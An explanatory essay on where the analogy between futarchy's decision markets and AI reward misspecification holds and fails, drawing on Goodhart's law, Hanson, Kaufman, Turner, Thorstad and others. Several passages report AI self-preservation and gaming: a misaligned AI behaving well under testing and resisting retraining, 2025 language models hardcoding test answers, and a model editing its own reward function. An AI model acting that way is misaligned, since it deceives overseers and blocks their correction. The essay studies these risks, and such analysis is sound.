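# Where the reward-misspecification analogy for decision markets breaks down

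## What is a decision market, and why compare it to an AI with the wrong reward?

A decision market is a set of markets that forecast an outcome under each available option, so that the forecasts can guide or determine the choice. A company unsure about its chief executive could open one market in its future share price if the executive stays and another if the executive goes, then compare the two forecasts. The economist Robin Hanson described decision markets in a 1999 article and then proposed a form of government based on them, which he named futarchy. Voters would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would choose the policies expected to raise it. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) gives the standard account.

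In *Futarchy Futurism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that substantial trials of futarchy have finally begun, 25 years after he invented it. The trials are small compared with a national government. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 research report from the investment firm Galaxy, puts the money under decision markets at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs (online organizations that hold and spend cryptocurrency).

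People who work on AI safety have their own reasons to be nervous about futarchy. They have spent years studying capable systems that pursue a measurable goal that leaves out something people care about. A futarchy also has a measurable goal and a powerful process that searches for ways to advance it.

### Called-off bets

In an ordinary betting market, a contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If people trade it at $0.70, we can read the price as a rough consensus that the event has a 70% chance. A market can forecast a quantity in the same way. Suppose official agencies will later publish a welfare score W, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a contract pays $W. A price of $0.55 is then a forecast that W will be about 0.55.

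To help the government choose between a new policy N and the status quo Q, the exchange runs one such market for each. It cancels every trade on the option the government turns down and refunds the traders. Since a bet on N only counts if N becomes law, a trader deciding what to pay should consider only futures in which N is law. The conditional price in that market therefore estimates E[W|N], the expected value of the metric given N, and the price in the other market estimates E[W|Q].

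Suppose N is a plan to rebuild a country's ports. Contracts on W given N trade at $0.58, and contracts on W given Q at $0.55. Maria, who knows shipping, thinks the plan would bring W to 0.62, so she buys 1,000 contracts on N for $580. If the government rejects the plan, she gets her $580 back. If the government adopts it and W comes out at 0.63, she collects $630, a gain of $50. If W comes out at 0.50, she loses $80. The market is useful because her buying also pushes the price toward her estimate, say to $0.60, which lets other people learn some of what she knows about ports.

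N becomes law when the price of W given N is clearly above the price of W given Q. Because prices fluctuate, "clearly" needs a definition. In the 2007 draft of the paper, Hanson suggests, as an example, a gap of at least twice the bid-ask spread (the distance between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell) in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. With spreads of one cent, the port plan needs a gap of two cents. Its gap is five cents, so the plan passes if that gap holds for both weeks.

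The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that conditional markets reveal correlation, not causation. An example with two coins shows how this can happen. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise, it always lands tails. A contract on each coin pays $1 for heads. A day before the market closes, the organizer reveals which kind of coin B is. After the close, he flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Before the reveal, A is the better coin. But a bet on B will survive only if B turns out to be the heads coin, so it makes sense to pay far more than 59 cents for it, and real traders did so when Bolton Bailey ran the game.

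In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result and attributes it to new information that arrives after people set the price but before someone decides. His remedy is to base the decision directly on prices at a known moment, with no gap between the two. *Decision Selection Bias*, another post on Overcoming Bias, also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise pass, which keeps the estimates for the status quo unbiased. Whether these remedies are enough in practice is an open question, but they address bad forecasts of W, while the comparison with AI concerns what happens when traders forecast W well.

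### Voting on values

In a futarchy, elected representatives keep one job. They define the welfare metric and oversee its measurement after the fact. Hanson calls the metric GDP+ and offers a very simple starting version, a discounted average of the square root of each year's GDP. Up to scale,

W = Σ δᵗ √GDPₜ,

where δ is a little below 1, say 0.97, so that distant years count for less. The square root makes an extra dollar count for less in a rich year than in a poor one. Representatives could then add terms for lifespan, leisure, the environment, even happiness.

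The full rule has some safety features. Before a proposal becomes law, traders in another market can veto it if they expect it to lower welfare as the country will define it a year later. The veto is meant for what Hanson calls bugs in the welfare function, W. Traders who foresee that representatives will correct a mistake in W can profit by blocking a policy that exploits it. Courts can also strike down policies that violate constitutional rights. Anyone who pays a fee can make a proposal. In one of Hanson's illustrations, the fee is $100,000, and the proposer gets back ten times that if the proposal passes.

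This arrangement gives traders no reason to care about welfare itself. Maria's profit or loss depended only on the published value of W. Hanson regards this as a strength, and in one respect it is. Rich and selfish speculators could approve policies that hurt the rich, because each has little influence over policy but a lot over his own winnings. Hanson also acknowledges that speculators would approve a policy that they expected to raise the measured value of W without improving real welfare. He would therefore forbid markets to decide on proposals that substantially change how the agencies measure welfare.

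He also concedes that speculators can raise measured welfare either by raising real welfare or by widening the error between the two, and that the rule rewards both equally. He answers that firms and schools have long used imperfect measures and mostly manage. He thinks futarchy can handle hard-to-measure values better than a school that pays teachers by test scores. Teachers dislike gambling their salary on a noisy measure, but speculators are close to indifferent to risk, so representatives can put noisy measures into W freely. For instance, independent commissions could rank the beauty of city centers, and the median ranking could enter the metric. This helps only with values that somebody has thought to rank, while people in AI safety worry about the ones nobody has listed yet.

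### The wrong reward

Reward misspecification means training or directing an optimizer with a reward that does not match what its designers want. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, introduces it with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. The notes also quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that before people rely on a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere", they should make certain that its purpose is the one they actually want.

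Van Roy shows that a nearly correct reward need not produce nearly correct behavior, using an example from joint work with Marklund and Infanger. An agent waits in a common state where the reward is 0. Occasionally it reaches a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1 for each step it stays. From there it can move to a valuable goal and then back to the start. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal gives a reward of 100, repeating this cycle yields 99 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.97 per step.

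Suppose the designer knows that the stepping stone leads somewhere good, and so gives it a reward of 5 when its true reward is −1. By the designer's count, going round earns about 1.03 a step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average. The designer has treated a means as an end. Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using people's judgments about clips of play. People liked clips in which the character used a ladder to approach a key. The trained system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

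GDP is also largely a means. People want income for what they can do with it, but a metric built on GDP counts the income itself.

### Four ways for a metric to fail

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people really want) to diverge from its goal once someone uses it as a target. The name covers several mechanisms, and people often misunderstand each other because they have different ones in mind. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four. They can be illustrated with a regulator who cannot observe the true goal, G, and so keeps only the options that score high enough on a metric, W.

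- Regressional: W equals G plus noise, so selecting for a high W also selects for lucky noise. A government that funds the ten job-training schemes with the best trial results will get less than the trials promised.
- Extremal: selection pushes into territory where the old relationship between W and G no longer holds. A city finds that its denser districts are livelier, and builds one at ten times the density of anything in its data.
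- Causal: the regulator's own action moves W by a route that does not pass through G. A ministry raises the graduation rate by lowering the pass mark.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the metric. In the (possibly legendary) case from colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Regressional Goodhart is always present when the measure is inexact, but it is usually mild. In the simple model, a high W still goes with a high G, though G is lower than W suggests. The other three kinds can make G fall while W rises. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power someone directs at optimizing the proxy. We can call this optimization pressure, meaning how far selection on the metric moves choices away from what people would have chosen without it. A country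 that passes every law expected to raise GDP applies much more pressure than one that publishes GDP and looks at it occasionally.

Hanson assumes that observers can tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones after the fact, and that GDP does a fair job of it. That seems true of existing nations, but none of them chose its laws by maximizing GDP. In a nation that did, GDP might become a less reliable guide because of extremal Goodhart.

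### Kaufman's challenge

In a short blog post, *Futarchy and Unfriendly AI*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) noted that the people who warned about a powerful AI maximizing a flawed metric were often the same people who liked futarchy. In both cases, he pointed out, people write down what they value and hand the result to "an indifferent optimizer". He asked why futarchy would be very good if such an AI would be very dangerous.

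In the discussion that followed, someone asked for a futarchy disaster comparable to an AI turning the universe into paper clips. Kaufman thought this was a low bar, since nobody expects a legislature to put paper clips in its welfare metric. As an equally obvious disaster, he suggested a law forcing everyone to have their brain's pleasure centers stimulated, under a metric that includes human pleasure. He also gave a milder, more likely example involving childcare and GDP.

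Ana and Ben are neighbors, and each stays at home with a small child. GDP doesn't count this care because it is unpaid. Then Ana starts paying Ben $20,000 a year to look after her child, and Ben pays Ana $20,000 a year to look after his. Neither is richer, and two adults are still looking after two children, but GDP has gone up by $40,000. If a million pairs of parents do this in a country with a GDP of $1 trillion, GDP rises by 4%, and each year's term in Hanson's square-root formula rises by about 2%.

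Now let policy N be a tax credit for paid childcare, generous enough that most parents at home make the swap. Traders who understand national accounting can see that W is higher given N than given Q, and they buy accordingly. A trader who sells because the policy seems absurd loses money to them. The price gap lasts two weeks, and the credit becomes law. Parents who wanted to look after their own children now spend the day looking after someone else's. Time with one's own child is an unmeasured value, meaning something people care about that does not enter the metric. The credit is an exploit, meaning a policy that raises the metric while lowering welfare as people would judge it.

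Kaufman called GDP per person one of the best measures of how a country is doing, often better than attempts to measure more directly what people care about. But he argued that strong enough pressure to raise it would turn all the small tasks of the day into market work.

Changing the metric would fix this case. Hanson lists home production among the extensions to GDP that economists have already explored. If W counted unpaid childcare at its market price, the swap would move $40,000 from one category to another without changing the total. The example therefore stands in for whatever the metric still leaves out when trading starts, and doesn't show that futarchy must go wrong over childcare.

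The childcare credit also involves several of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. It moves GDP by a route that bypasses welfare, which is causal Goodhart. It brings paid childcare to a level at which GDP no longer means what it used to, which is extremal Goodhart. If a firm that processes childcare payments drafted the credit to gain fees and a tenfold refund, the case is also partly adversarial.

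### What the defenders answer

In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies to critics who bring up Goodhart's law that every political system has some measure that determines who wins. Kaufman's commenters instead listed ways in which futarchy differs from the AI in the thought experiment.

1. It has few degrees of freedom. Traders can only choose among proposals that somebody has written down, and laws act on the world through people and institutions. A superintelligent AI could find strategies that no legislator would think of.
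2. It works at human speed. Proposals take weeks to pass and longer to carry out.
3. People can ignore its outputs. If the markets approve something ridiculous enough, officials and citizens can refuse to go along.
4. It operates in public. Anyone can see the proposals and the prices, whereas the AI, as the commenters pictured it, takes in a set of values and puts out a strategy, with no view of what goes on in between.
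5. Voters can revise the metric. The AI's designers set its goal once and for all, while elected representatives can amend W whenever they see it going wrong.

A sixth difference is that a futarchy has no single agent behind it with its own plans and goals. Abram Demski, in *Futarchy fix*, still finds it useful to view a futarchy as an agent and ask whether it is aligned.

Wiener described two conditions for trouble: a wrong purpose and a machine that people cannot efficiently interfere with. The commenters mostly dispute that the second condition applies to decision markets. Ignoring an output and revising the metric are both overrides, meaning acts by voters or their representatives that block or reverse a market choice or change the metric. Slowness and publicity matter largely because they might give people the time and information to override.

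The comparison also assumes an AI whose goal its makers fix in advance. Developers now commonly have the system learn its reward from human choices instead of writing the reward by hand. Van Roy says that this often works better but remains prone to the same failures, and recommends that systems keep learning about the reward as they act. Such a system could have checked whether Midas wanted his food turned to gold too. This possibility narrows the fifth difference, because a defender of futarchy can't assume that only the political side has revisable goals.

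### Blunting and delaying

A difference between futarchy and a misdirected AI can be perfectly real and still not help much. What counts is its effect on the total damage, so it helps to say what the total is made of. Let an exploit do harm h in each year that it remains in force. The correction lag is the time from its adoption to its reversal, made up of the time people take to notice and the time they take to act. If F stands for any harm that outlasts the reversal, then

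total damage = h × (time to notice + time to act) + F.

Suppose the childcare credit reduces the country's welfare by 10 units a year, does no lasting harm once repealed, and stays in force for three years because voters need two years to notice the harm and one more to repeal it. The total damage is 30 units. A feature of futarchy would delay this failure if it made people slower to come up with the credit, so that it passed five years later. If nothing else changed, the country would suffer the same 30 units of damage, five years later. A feature would blunt the failure if it lowered the total damage in the long run. For example, if it let voters notice the harm within six months, the credit would last a year and a half and do 15 units of damage.

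Some delays lead to blunting, for example when someone uses the five years to add home production to the metric before anybody proposes the credit. Conversely, a feature that halves the yearly harm may not reduce the total, because a milder harm is harder to spot. If voters take six years to notice and repeal the credit instead of three, the country loses 5 units a year for six years instead of 10 a year for three, which is 30 units either way.

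## What changes when no single agent is doing the optimizing?

A futarchy contains traders, proposers, judges and representatives, none of whom has to care about maximizing W. An AI trained on the wrong reward might be a single agent with its own goals, and many of the worst scenarios in AI safety start from what those goals might be. Defenders of futarchy therefore have a point when they say the comparison assumes an agent that a futarchy doesn't have. The strength of this objection depends on what has gone wrong with the AI.

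### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Outer misalignment means that the designers gave a system the wrong objective. Van Roy's agent, which sat on the stepping stone forever, did exactly what it was rewarded for. Inner misalignment means that a trained system ends up with aims that differ from its objective, which can happen even if the objective is right. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

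Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that some gap between a system and its objective is unavoidable. They look at how badly a system does on its objective in the real world, compare that with the best possible system, and split the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the ideal behavior. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the world. Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best network available. None of these errors can be negative, so a system satisfies its objective exactly only if all three are zero, and in practice none of them is.

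Much of the shortfall consists of ordinary mistakes, such as mislabeled photographs. Estimation error is more worrying because it changes what the system learns. A model trained only on images of insects in natural settings may treat leaves as a sign of an insect, and then miss an insect on a bare table. Many aims fit the same training data, so developers can't determine from the data alone which one the system has acquired.

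### What a decision rule can't do

If an AI has acquired an aim that its developers would object to, and understands its situation well enough to know this, it has a reason to behave well during testing and pursue the aim later. It also has a reason to resist retraining, because retraining would replace the aim. Both dangers arise only if something inside the system keeps a goal from one situation to the next and plans around it.

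The decision rule of a futarchy contains nothing of the kind. It comes down to one comparison:

adopt N if P(W|N) − P(W|Q) > m,

where P is a market price and m is the margin that counts as clear (two cents in the port example). The rule can't approve harmless policies for ten years to win the voters' trust and then turn on them. It doesn't resist correction either. If representatives amend W on Monday to count unpaid childcare, then on Tuesday the markets start ranking proposals by the new W. Even the traders have little reason to fight the amendment for the sake of their existing bets, because Hanson requires the statistical agencies to go on publishing values for every past definition that still has bets riding on it. Maria's contract on the old W pays out on the old W. The owner of a firm that processes childcare payments may well fight the amendment, but he is an ordinary lobbyist, and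 democracies already have those.

This difference lowers the total damage. If an AI hides its aims and resists shutdown, people may take a very long time to notice and may never manage to act, and the harm that remains after any reversal could be enormous. A rule doesn't resist correction, so the correction lag depends on people and institutions. That lag can still be long, but no superhuman adversary is working to extend it.

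### A literal maximizer

The lack of an agent also makes a futarchy worse in one respect, which is easiest to see from an argument that reassured some people about AI. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objected to the common idea that a network trained on a reward will want that reward. He was discussing policy gradients, a family of training methods in which a high reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. A network trained this way might come to care about the task, something that merely accompanied the task, or nothing we would call a goal. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, a system is rewarded for eating pizza, and a reward optimizer would take the reward without eating the pizza.

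Later experience has mostly fitted this picture, though it isn't very reassuring. Language models in 2025 often gamed their tasks, for instance by writing a program that contained the answers to its tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this kind of thing a lot. But gaming a task is different from pursuing the reward signal itself. When Anthropic researchers gave a model a series of tasks that ended with a chance to edit its own reward function, it did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner still thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models are now trained on text about rewards, and about AIs that pursue them, before this stage of training begins.

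A decision rule, by contrast, always selects for W. It will approve a policy that raises W without changing anyone's life, and reject one that improves everyone's life without changing W. By Turner's definition, a futarchy is a perfect reward optimizer, with conditional prices in place of the reward.

A futarchy makes mistakes that resemble the three kinds of error Maier and colleagues describe. Perhaps nobody has written down the best policy, or the traders have poor data. The margin m also rules out small improvements. These mistakes make a futarchy worse at raising W, but they don't introduce another value that might restrain it.

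Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would consider giving every living person a tumor to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A model's answers in a chat are weak evidence about what it would do with real power, and models that can explain why cheating is wrong still cheat on coding tests. But such a model has at least some grasp of what the instruction was for, which a comparison between two prices lacks. Individual traders have that grasp too, but one who refuses to bet on a repugnant policy mostly leaves the profit to somebody else.

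How bad this gets depends on optimization pressure, and Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work to argue that nobody can know in advance at what point more pressure starts to do harm. They are writing about general-purpose AI, and whether real systems meet the mathematical conditions is open to dispute. But this part of the argument doesn't require the optimizer to have a mind, so if it is sound, it applies to any procedure that selects hard enough on a flawed W.

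### Policies that change the measurement

The purest exploit would be a policy that changes the statistics without changing the country. Hanson expects speculators to approve such policies, so he would not let them decide on them. In his detailed design, a valid policy "may not substantially and systematically influence how welfare is defined or measured", and courts decide whether a policy is valid. He also wants several agencies to collect the same data separately, with the median of their figures as the official one. If a treaty obliges two nations to give each other's welfare some weight, he would split it, with markets deciding on the ordinary provisions and elected representatives deciding on the weights.

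These precautions would stop a proposal to let the finance ministry calculate GDP. A ban on cash is a harder case. Suppose recorded GDP is $1 trillion, and another $50 billion of plumbing, cleaning and market trading goes unrecorded because customers pay in cash. If the ban brings half of this onto the books, recorded GDP rises by 2.5% and its square root by about 1.2%, even if no more work is done than before. Traders would count this in the ban's favor. But people also want the ban for other reasons, such as reducing tax evasion, and it wouldn't change the statisticians' methods. A court would have to decide whether the ban influences how the agencies measure welfare or only the results they get.

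The word "substantially" creates another loophole. Twenty provisions that each raise measured GDP by 0.2% without making anyone richer would together raise it by about 4%. None of them would exceed the margin m alone, but they could pass as clauses in larger bills, and a judge who looked at any one of them would find its effect trivial.

A policy can also raise W by changing what voters will later decide to measure. A discounted sum over all future years never ends, so agencies would have to go on calculating every old definition of W forever. To avoid this, Hanson suggests that this year's total could combine this year's welfare with next year's total, as representatives define it next year. For instance,

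Wₜ = 0.03 wₜ + 0.97 Wₜ₊₁,

where wₜ is welfare in year t alone. Now suppose that a policy will lead next year's representatives to drop pollution from the definition, and that the country scores 0.05 higher without it. Today's W goes up by about 0.049, and the air is no cleaner. The veto market doesn't help, because it judges the policy by the definition a year from now, after the representatives have made the change.

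Hanson says we should be wary of letting markets alter the political process that produces the definition of welfare, which would cover a bill to redraw voting districts. But policies on schools, immigration and broadcasting also affect who votes and what they care about. A court that enforced this ban strictly would have to keep markets out of much of ordinary government. Otherwise, markets would shape the values that are supposed to direct them. Hanson also suggests averaging welfare over the next twenty years and letting a later definition affect only the final term, which would reduce but not eliminate what traders could gain from a change in the definition.

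### Entrenchment without intent

In AI safety, the main reason to expect an AI to seek power is instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent wants, it is usually more likely to get it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Maier and colleagues state the idea without mentioning wants. Controls on a system rule out some of its high-scoring behavior, so strong optimization favors whatever gets around the controls.

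A futarchy selects among policies, and some policies weaken controls. Suppose the markets have approved a batch of laws that traders expect to add 0.10 to W if officials carry them out. Many officials find some of these laws objectionable and drag their feet, so traders expect 40% of the gain never to arrive. Someone proposes to fine any official who fails to carry out an approved law within 90 days, which traders expect to cut the loss to 10%. Foot-dragging occasionally stops a real blunder, and traders put the value of that at 0.005. In general, if G is the expected gain from the approved laws, q and q′ are the shares lost to resistance before and after the new law, and c is the measured good that the resistance did, then

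change in W = (q − q′)G − c.

Here this comes to (0.40 − 0.10) × 0.10 − 0.005 = 0.025. The margin is 0.02, so the proposal passes.

Some of the laws that the officials were resisting may be exploits, and that may be why they resisted them. But an exploit harms values that W doesn't measure, so preventing one adds nothing to W. The sum therefore counts all the harm from this kind of override but only a small part of its benefit. A trader who buys contracts on the proposal only has to be right about W, even if she has no interest in anybody's power.

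Someone has to write the proposal for this to happen. With a fee of $100,000 and a tenfold refund, it pays to submit anything with more than a 10% chance of passing, so the proposer doesn't need to want power either. Traders also have to expect the policy to raise W by more than the margin. Finally, the rules have to allow the policy, and here they do, because fining officials affects neither the definition nor the measurement of welfare and violates no obvious constitutional right. Under Hanson's basic rule, an approved policy overrides any conflicting law outside the constitution, so it would override a civil-service statute that protected the officials.

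If a law like this one made voters need four years instead of one to repeal the childcare credit, the credit's total damage would double from 30 units to 60.

Hanson also allows markets to approve easier versions of their own procedure. If the basic rule required a price gap to last a year, traders could use it to set up a second regime that requires only a week. They could also cut a $10 million proposal fee to $10,000. He means this as a way to find good settings by experiment. Traders could later use the basic rule to cancel a regime that works badly, but they would judge how well it works by W.

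#### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments that AI will seek power are missing a step. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

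Thorstad is also unconvinced by attempts to prove the point mathematically. Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, most of the shuffles will favor actions that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves only one option, so it seems that most agents would avoid it. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. Because Dreamland has so many options, the same reasoning implies that most agents would enter it, and that we could neutralize a dangerous AI by telling it about the place. He concludes that counting shuffled rewards reveals little about what an agent with particular values, learned in a particular way, will do.

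The step from "would help" to "will pursue" is much shorter for a futarchy, because a proposal becomes law if traders expect it to raise W by enough. The rule doesn't weigh fairness or the rule of law against W, except where courts enforce them. There is also no need to count shuffled rewards, since W is public and traders can ask directly whether weakening some form of override would raise it.

Sometimes the proposal would fail because c in the formula would be large. Investors may be afraid of a government that nobody can stop, and officials who can refuse an order may prevent a lot of measurable harm. This part of Thorstad's argument carries over well. One example in which a weaker override could raise W doesn't show that it usually would, or that a futarchy would go on to remove every check. Once the fines have cut the officials' resistance to 10%, stopping the rest would add at most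 0.01, which is below the margin. An AI set on power could take that last step anyway, as part of a longer plan. But the margin is a limited safeguard, because W covers many future years and traders will also credit a proposal with any later gains it makes possible.

Writing the powers of override into the constitution would close some of the gap, but it would protect only the powers that somebody thought to write down. Those probably wouldn't include a middle-ranking official's reluctance to carry out a law she finds repugnant.

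### The whole futarchy as an agent

Demski asks whether a futarchy as a whole is aligned with the people it governs. He grants that a misaligned futarchy looks less bad than a misaligned superhuman AI, since it consists of people, who could presumably just stop. But he finds two failures: a bet on an unlikely event can pay someone to cause it, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet after human extinction.

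Suppose policy N has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings W to 0.70, while the status quo is safe and gives 0.60. If we score extinction as zero, N is worth 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56 and we should reject it. But a trader pricing a contract on N considers only the futures in which she gets paid, and in those W is 0.70. N's contract therefore trades ten cents above the status quo contract, and N becomes law. This can happen even if every trader is horrified by the risk, because none of them can profit by trading on it.

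Demski notes that markets have a milder version of this problem whenever the value of money varies between outcomes. If money will be worth half as much in some outcome, traders will pay half as much for a bet on it, and the price will understate the outcome's probability. An observer can correct for this by scaling the price back up, but not if money will be worth nothing. Hanson suggests that the welfare measure include an estimate of how close the country has come to destruction. Demski likewise wants a trusted system that can judge the danger before it arrives. Either repair could work, but a policy could then raise W by making the danger look smaller.

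In "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", Demski imagines a machine built only to make accurate forecasts. According to Nuño Sempere's summary in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the machine ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended, because people act on its forecasts. Part of it eventually turns out to be "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". This part sometimes distorts the machine's answers for its own ends, but the learning process keeps it because it is useful enough overall. The parable is fiction, but it describes how inner misalignment could arise in a system with a harmless objective, even if nobody planned to build an agent.

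Sempere gives real examples of forecasts that changed what they were forecasting. In the summer of 2014, researchers projected that there could be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further action. The projection prompted a response that helped keep it from coming true. In a futarchy, a forecast could instead help make itself true. Suppose firms will build new factories under policy N only if N's price is above $0.60. If they build, W will be 0.65, and if they don't, it will be 0.50. Both $0.65 and $0.50 are then accurate prices. With the status quo at $0.55, N becomes law if trading happens to settle at $0.65 and fails if it settles at $0.50, and no trader has made a mistake in either case. This needn't be harmful, since the factories are real. But it means that prices can help create the future they forecast, which undermines the idea that a market is a neutral tool for pursuing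 voters' values.

### Drift without an agent

Andrew Critch argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021) that some processes keep heading for the same result no matter who carries out each step. His simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and he hurries to catch up. It also doesn't much matter who walks in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than his alone.

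Critch describes a disaster that no single company or machine causes. In it, a "production web" of companies automate to keep up with each other. Whether they replace their managers first or their engineers, the companies that automate faster win business from the rest. GDP booms in countries with loose regulation, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Antitrust cases against the companies fail because goods are so cheap that nobody can show harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

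A reader of the post objected that a fully automated company could compete just as hard and still spend its profits as its shareholders wish. On this view, competition alone doesn't explain why humans lose out, and something must also be wrong with what the companies are aiming at. In a futarchy, the other problem is that selection is based on W, and W leaves things out. Persuading individuals one by one won't stop this, because if Maria declines to bet on the childcare credit, someone else will, and if one firm decides not to propose it, another can do so and collect the refund.

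Changing W would, though, and this gives a futarchy an advantage over the production web. Nobody writes down what competition between companies selects for, so nobody can amend it. A futarchy has a written metric and people whose job is to revise it, which helps as long as they can tell what the metric is missing.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about this too. It argues that people keep large systems such as economies and states serving their interests explicitly, through voting, boycotts and strikes, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work and judgment and so have to keep people reasonably well and willing to contribute. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If machines did most of the work, people's implicit influence would weaken without anybody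 seizing power, and the country could still look as if it were thriving by the usual economic measures.

A GDP metric would miss this. If GDP doubles while labor's share falls from 60% to 20%, total wages drop by a third, but the square root of GDP rises by 41%, so traders should favor the policies that caused this. Hanson mentions an alternative metric that divides GDP among subgroups of the population and adds up the square roots, which would register some of the loss if the subgroups were defined by income. The representatives would have to choose this metric before wage-earners lost their influence over them.

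*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who rejects that assumption can reasonably discount the forecast of Kulveit and colleagues. The distinction between explicit and implicit control is still useful, because futarchy gives up some implicit control at the start, whatever happens to AI. In an ordinary democracy, a bill has to get past hundreds of legislators and their staff, who apply values that no statute lists. A legislator with a small child at home can vote against the childcare credit even if she can't say what is wrong with it.

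## Does slow, limited search reduce the damage or spread it over years?

Kaufman's commenters noted, among other differences, that a futarchy has few options to choose from and works at human speed. A short list of options can make each choice less harmful. Slow adoption is less convincing as a protection because it may only delay the harm.

### Choosing from a short list

Suppose a proposal's score on the metric is W = G + X, where G is its true value and X is an error. Let G and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average proposal is then worth 0, and half of the variance in scores comes from differences in true value. The government looks at ten proposals and adopts the one with the highest score.

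W has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The best of ten normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives the winner a score of about 2.18. To find how much of this is true value, we can use a result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at 0, it reduces to

E[G | W] = W × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

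Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value is about 1.09. If the government chooses from 1,000 proposals instead, the winner scores about 4.58 and its true value is about 2.29.

Voters who expected 4.58 will be disappointed, but they are still twice as well off as they would have been with ten proposals, so they have no reason to wish the government had searched less. A government that could observe G directly would have got 3.24, so the error loses them about 30% of the possible gain. The same arithmetic applies if X is a forecasting error, which may partly explain why forecasts ran too high when Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, tried decision markets.

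Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case benign. Among the very top scorers, the correlation between metric and goal fades to nothing, but the goal keeps rising. They also let the error depend on the true value, which matters because an exploit scores well precisely by sacrificing something. If G has variance a, X has variance b and their covariance is c, then the expected true value of policies that score above a high bar m is roughly

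m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For instance, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25, so each extra point on the metric lowers welfare by a quarter of a point. But because the relationship is a straight line, such a metric would mislead people from the first choice, and somebody would probably notice that the places with high scores were miserable. A metric that works well for years and then stops working is more dangerous, and the normal model can't produce one.

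### Heavy tails

Extreme values are much more common in some distributions than in others. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but plenty of people are a thousand times as rich. Statisticians say that wealth has a heavy tail.

Heavy-tailed errors can reverse the reassuring result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a case in which true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the surviving options first climbs close to 1, then falls sharply toward the 0.5 that a random choice would give. Suppose a policy needs a score of at least 50 to survive. A policy worth 0.9 then needs an error of at least 49.1, and a policy worth 0.1 needs at least 49.9. Errors above these two thresholds are about equally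 rare, so a score above 50 is almost no evidence of which policy is better.

They also estimate roughly how selective one can safely be in this setting. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Safely picking the top tenth would require a correlation of about 0.995, and it is hard to imagine a measure of national welfare that tracks the goal so closely.

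This guide is too pessimistic if policies can have enormous real benefits as well as enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the metric keeps working very well when true value has a heavier tail than the error. Even when the error has the heavier tail, problems in one of their examples began only when selection reached the top one in about four million. Much therefore depends on whether the largest policy benefits exceed the largest errors in the metric, which is hard to know before such extremes occur.

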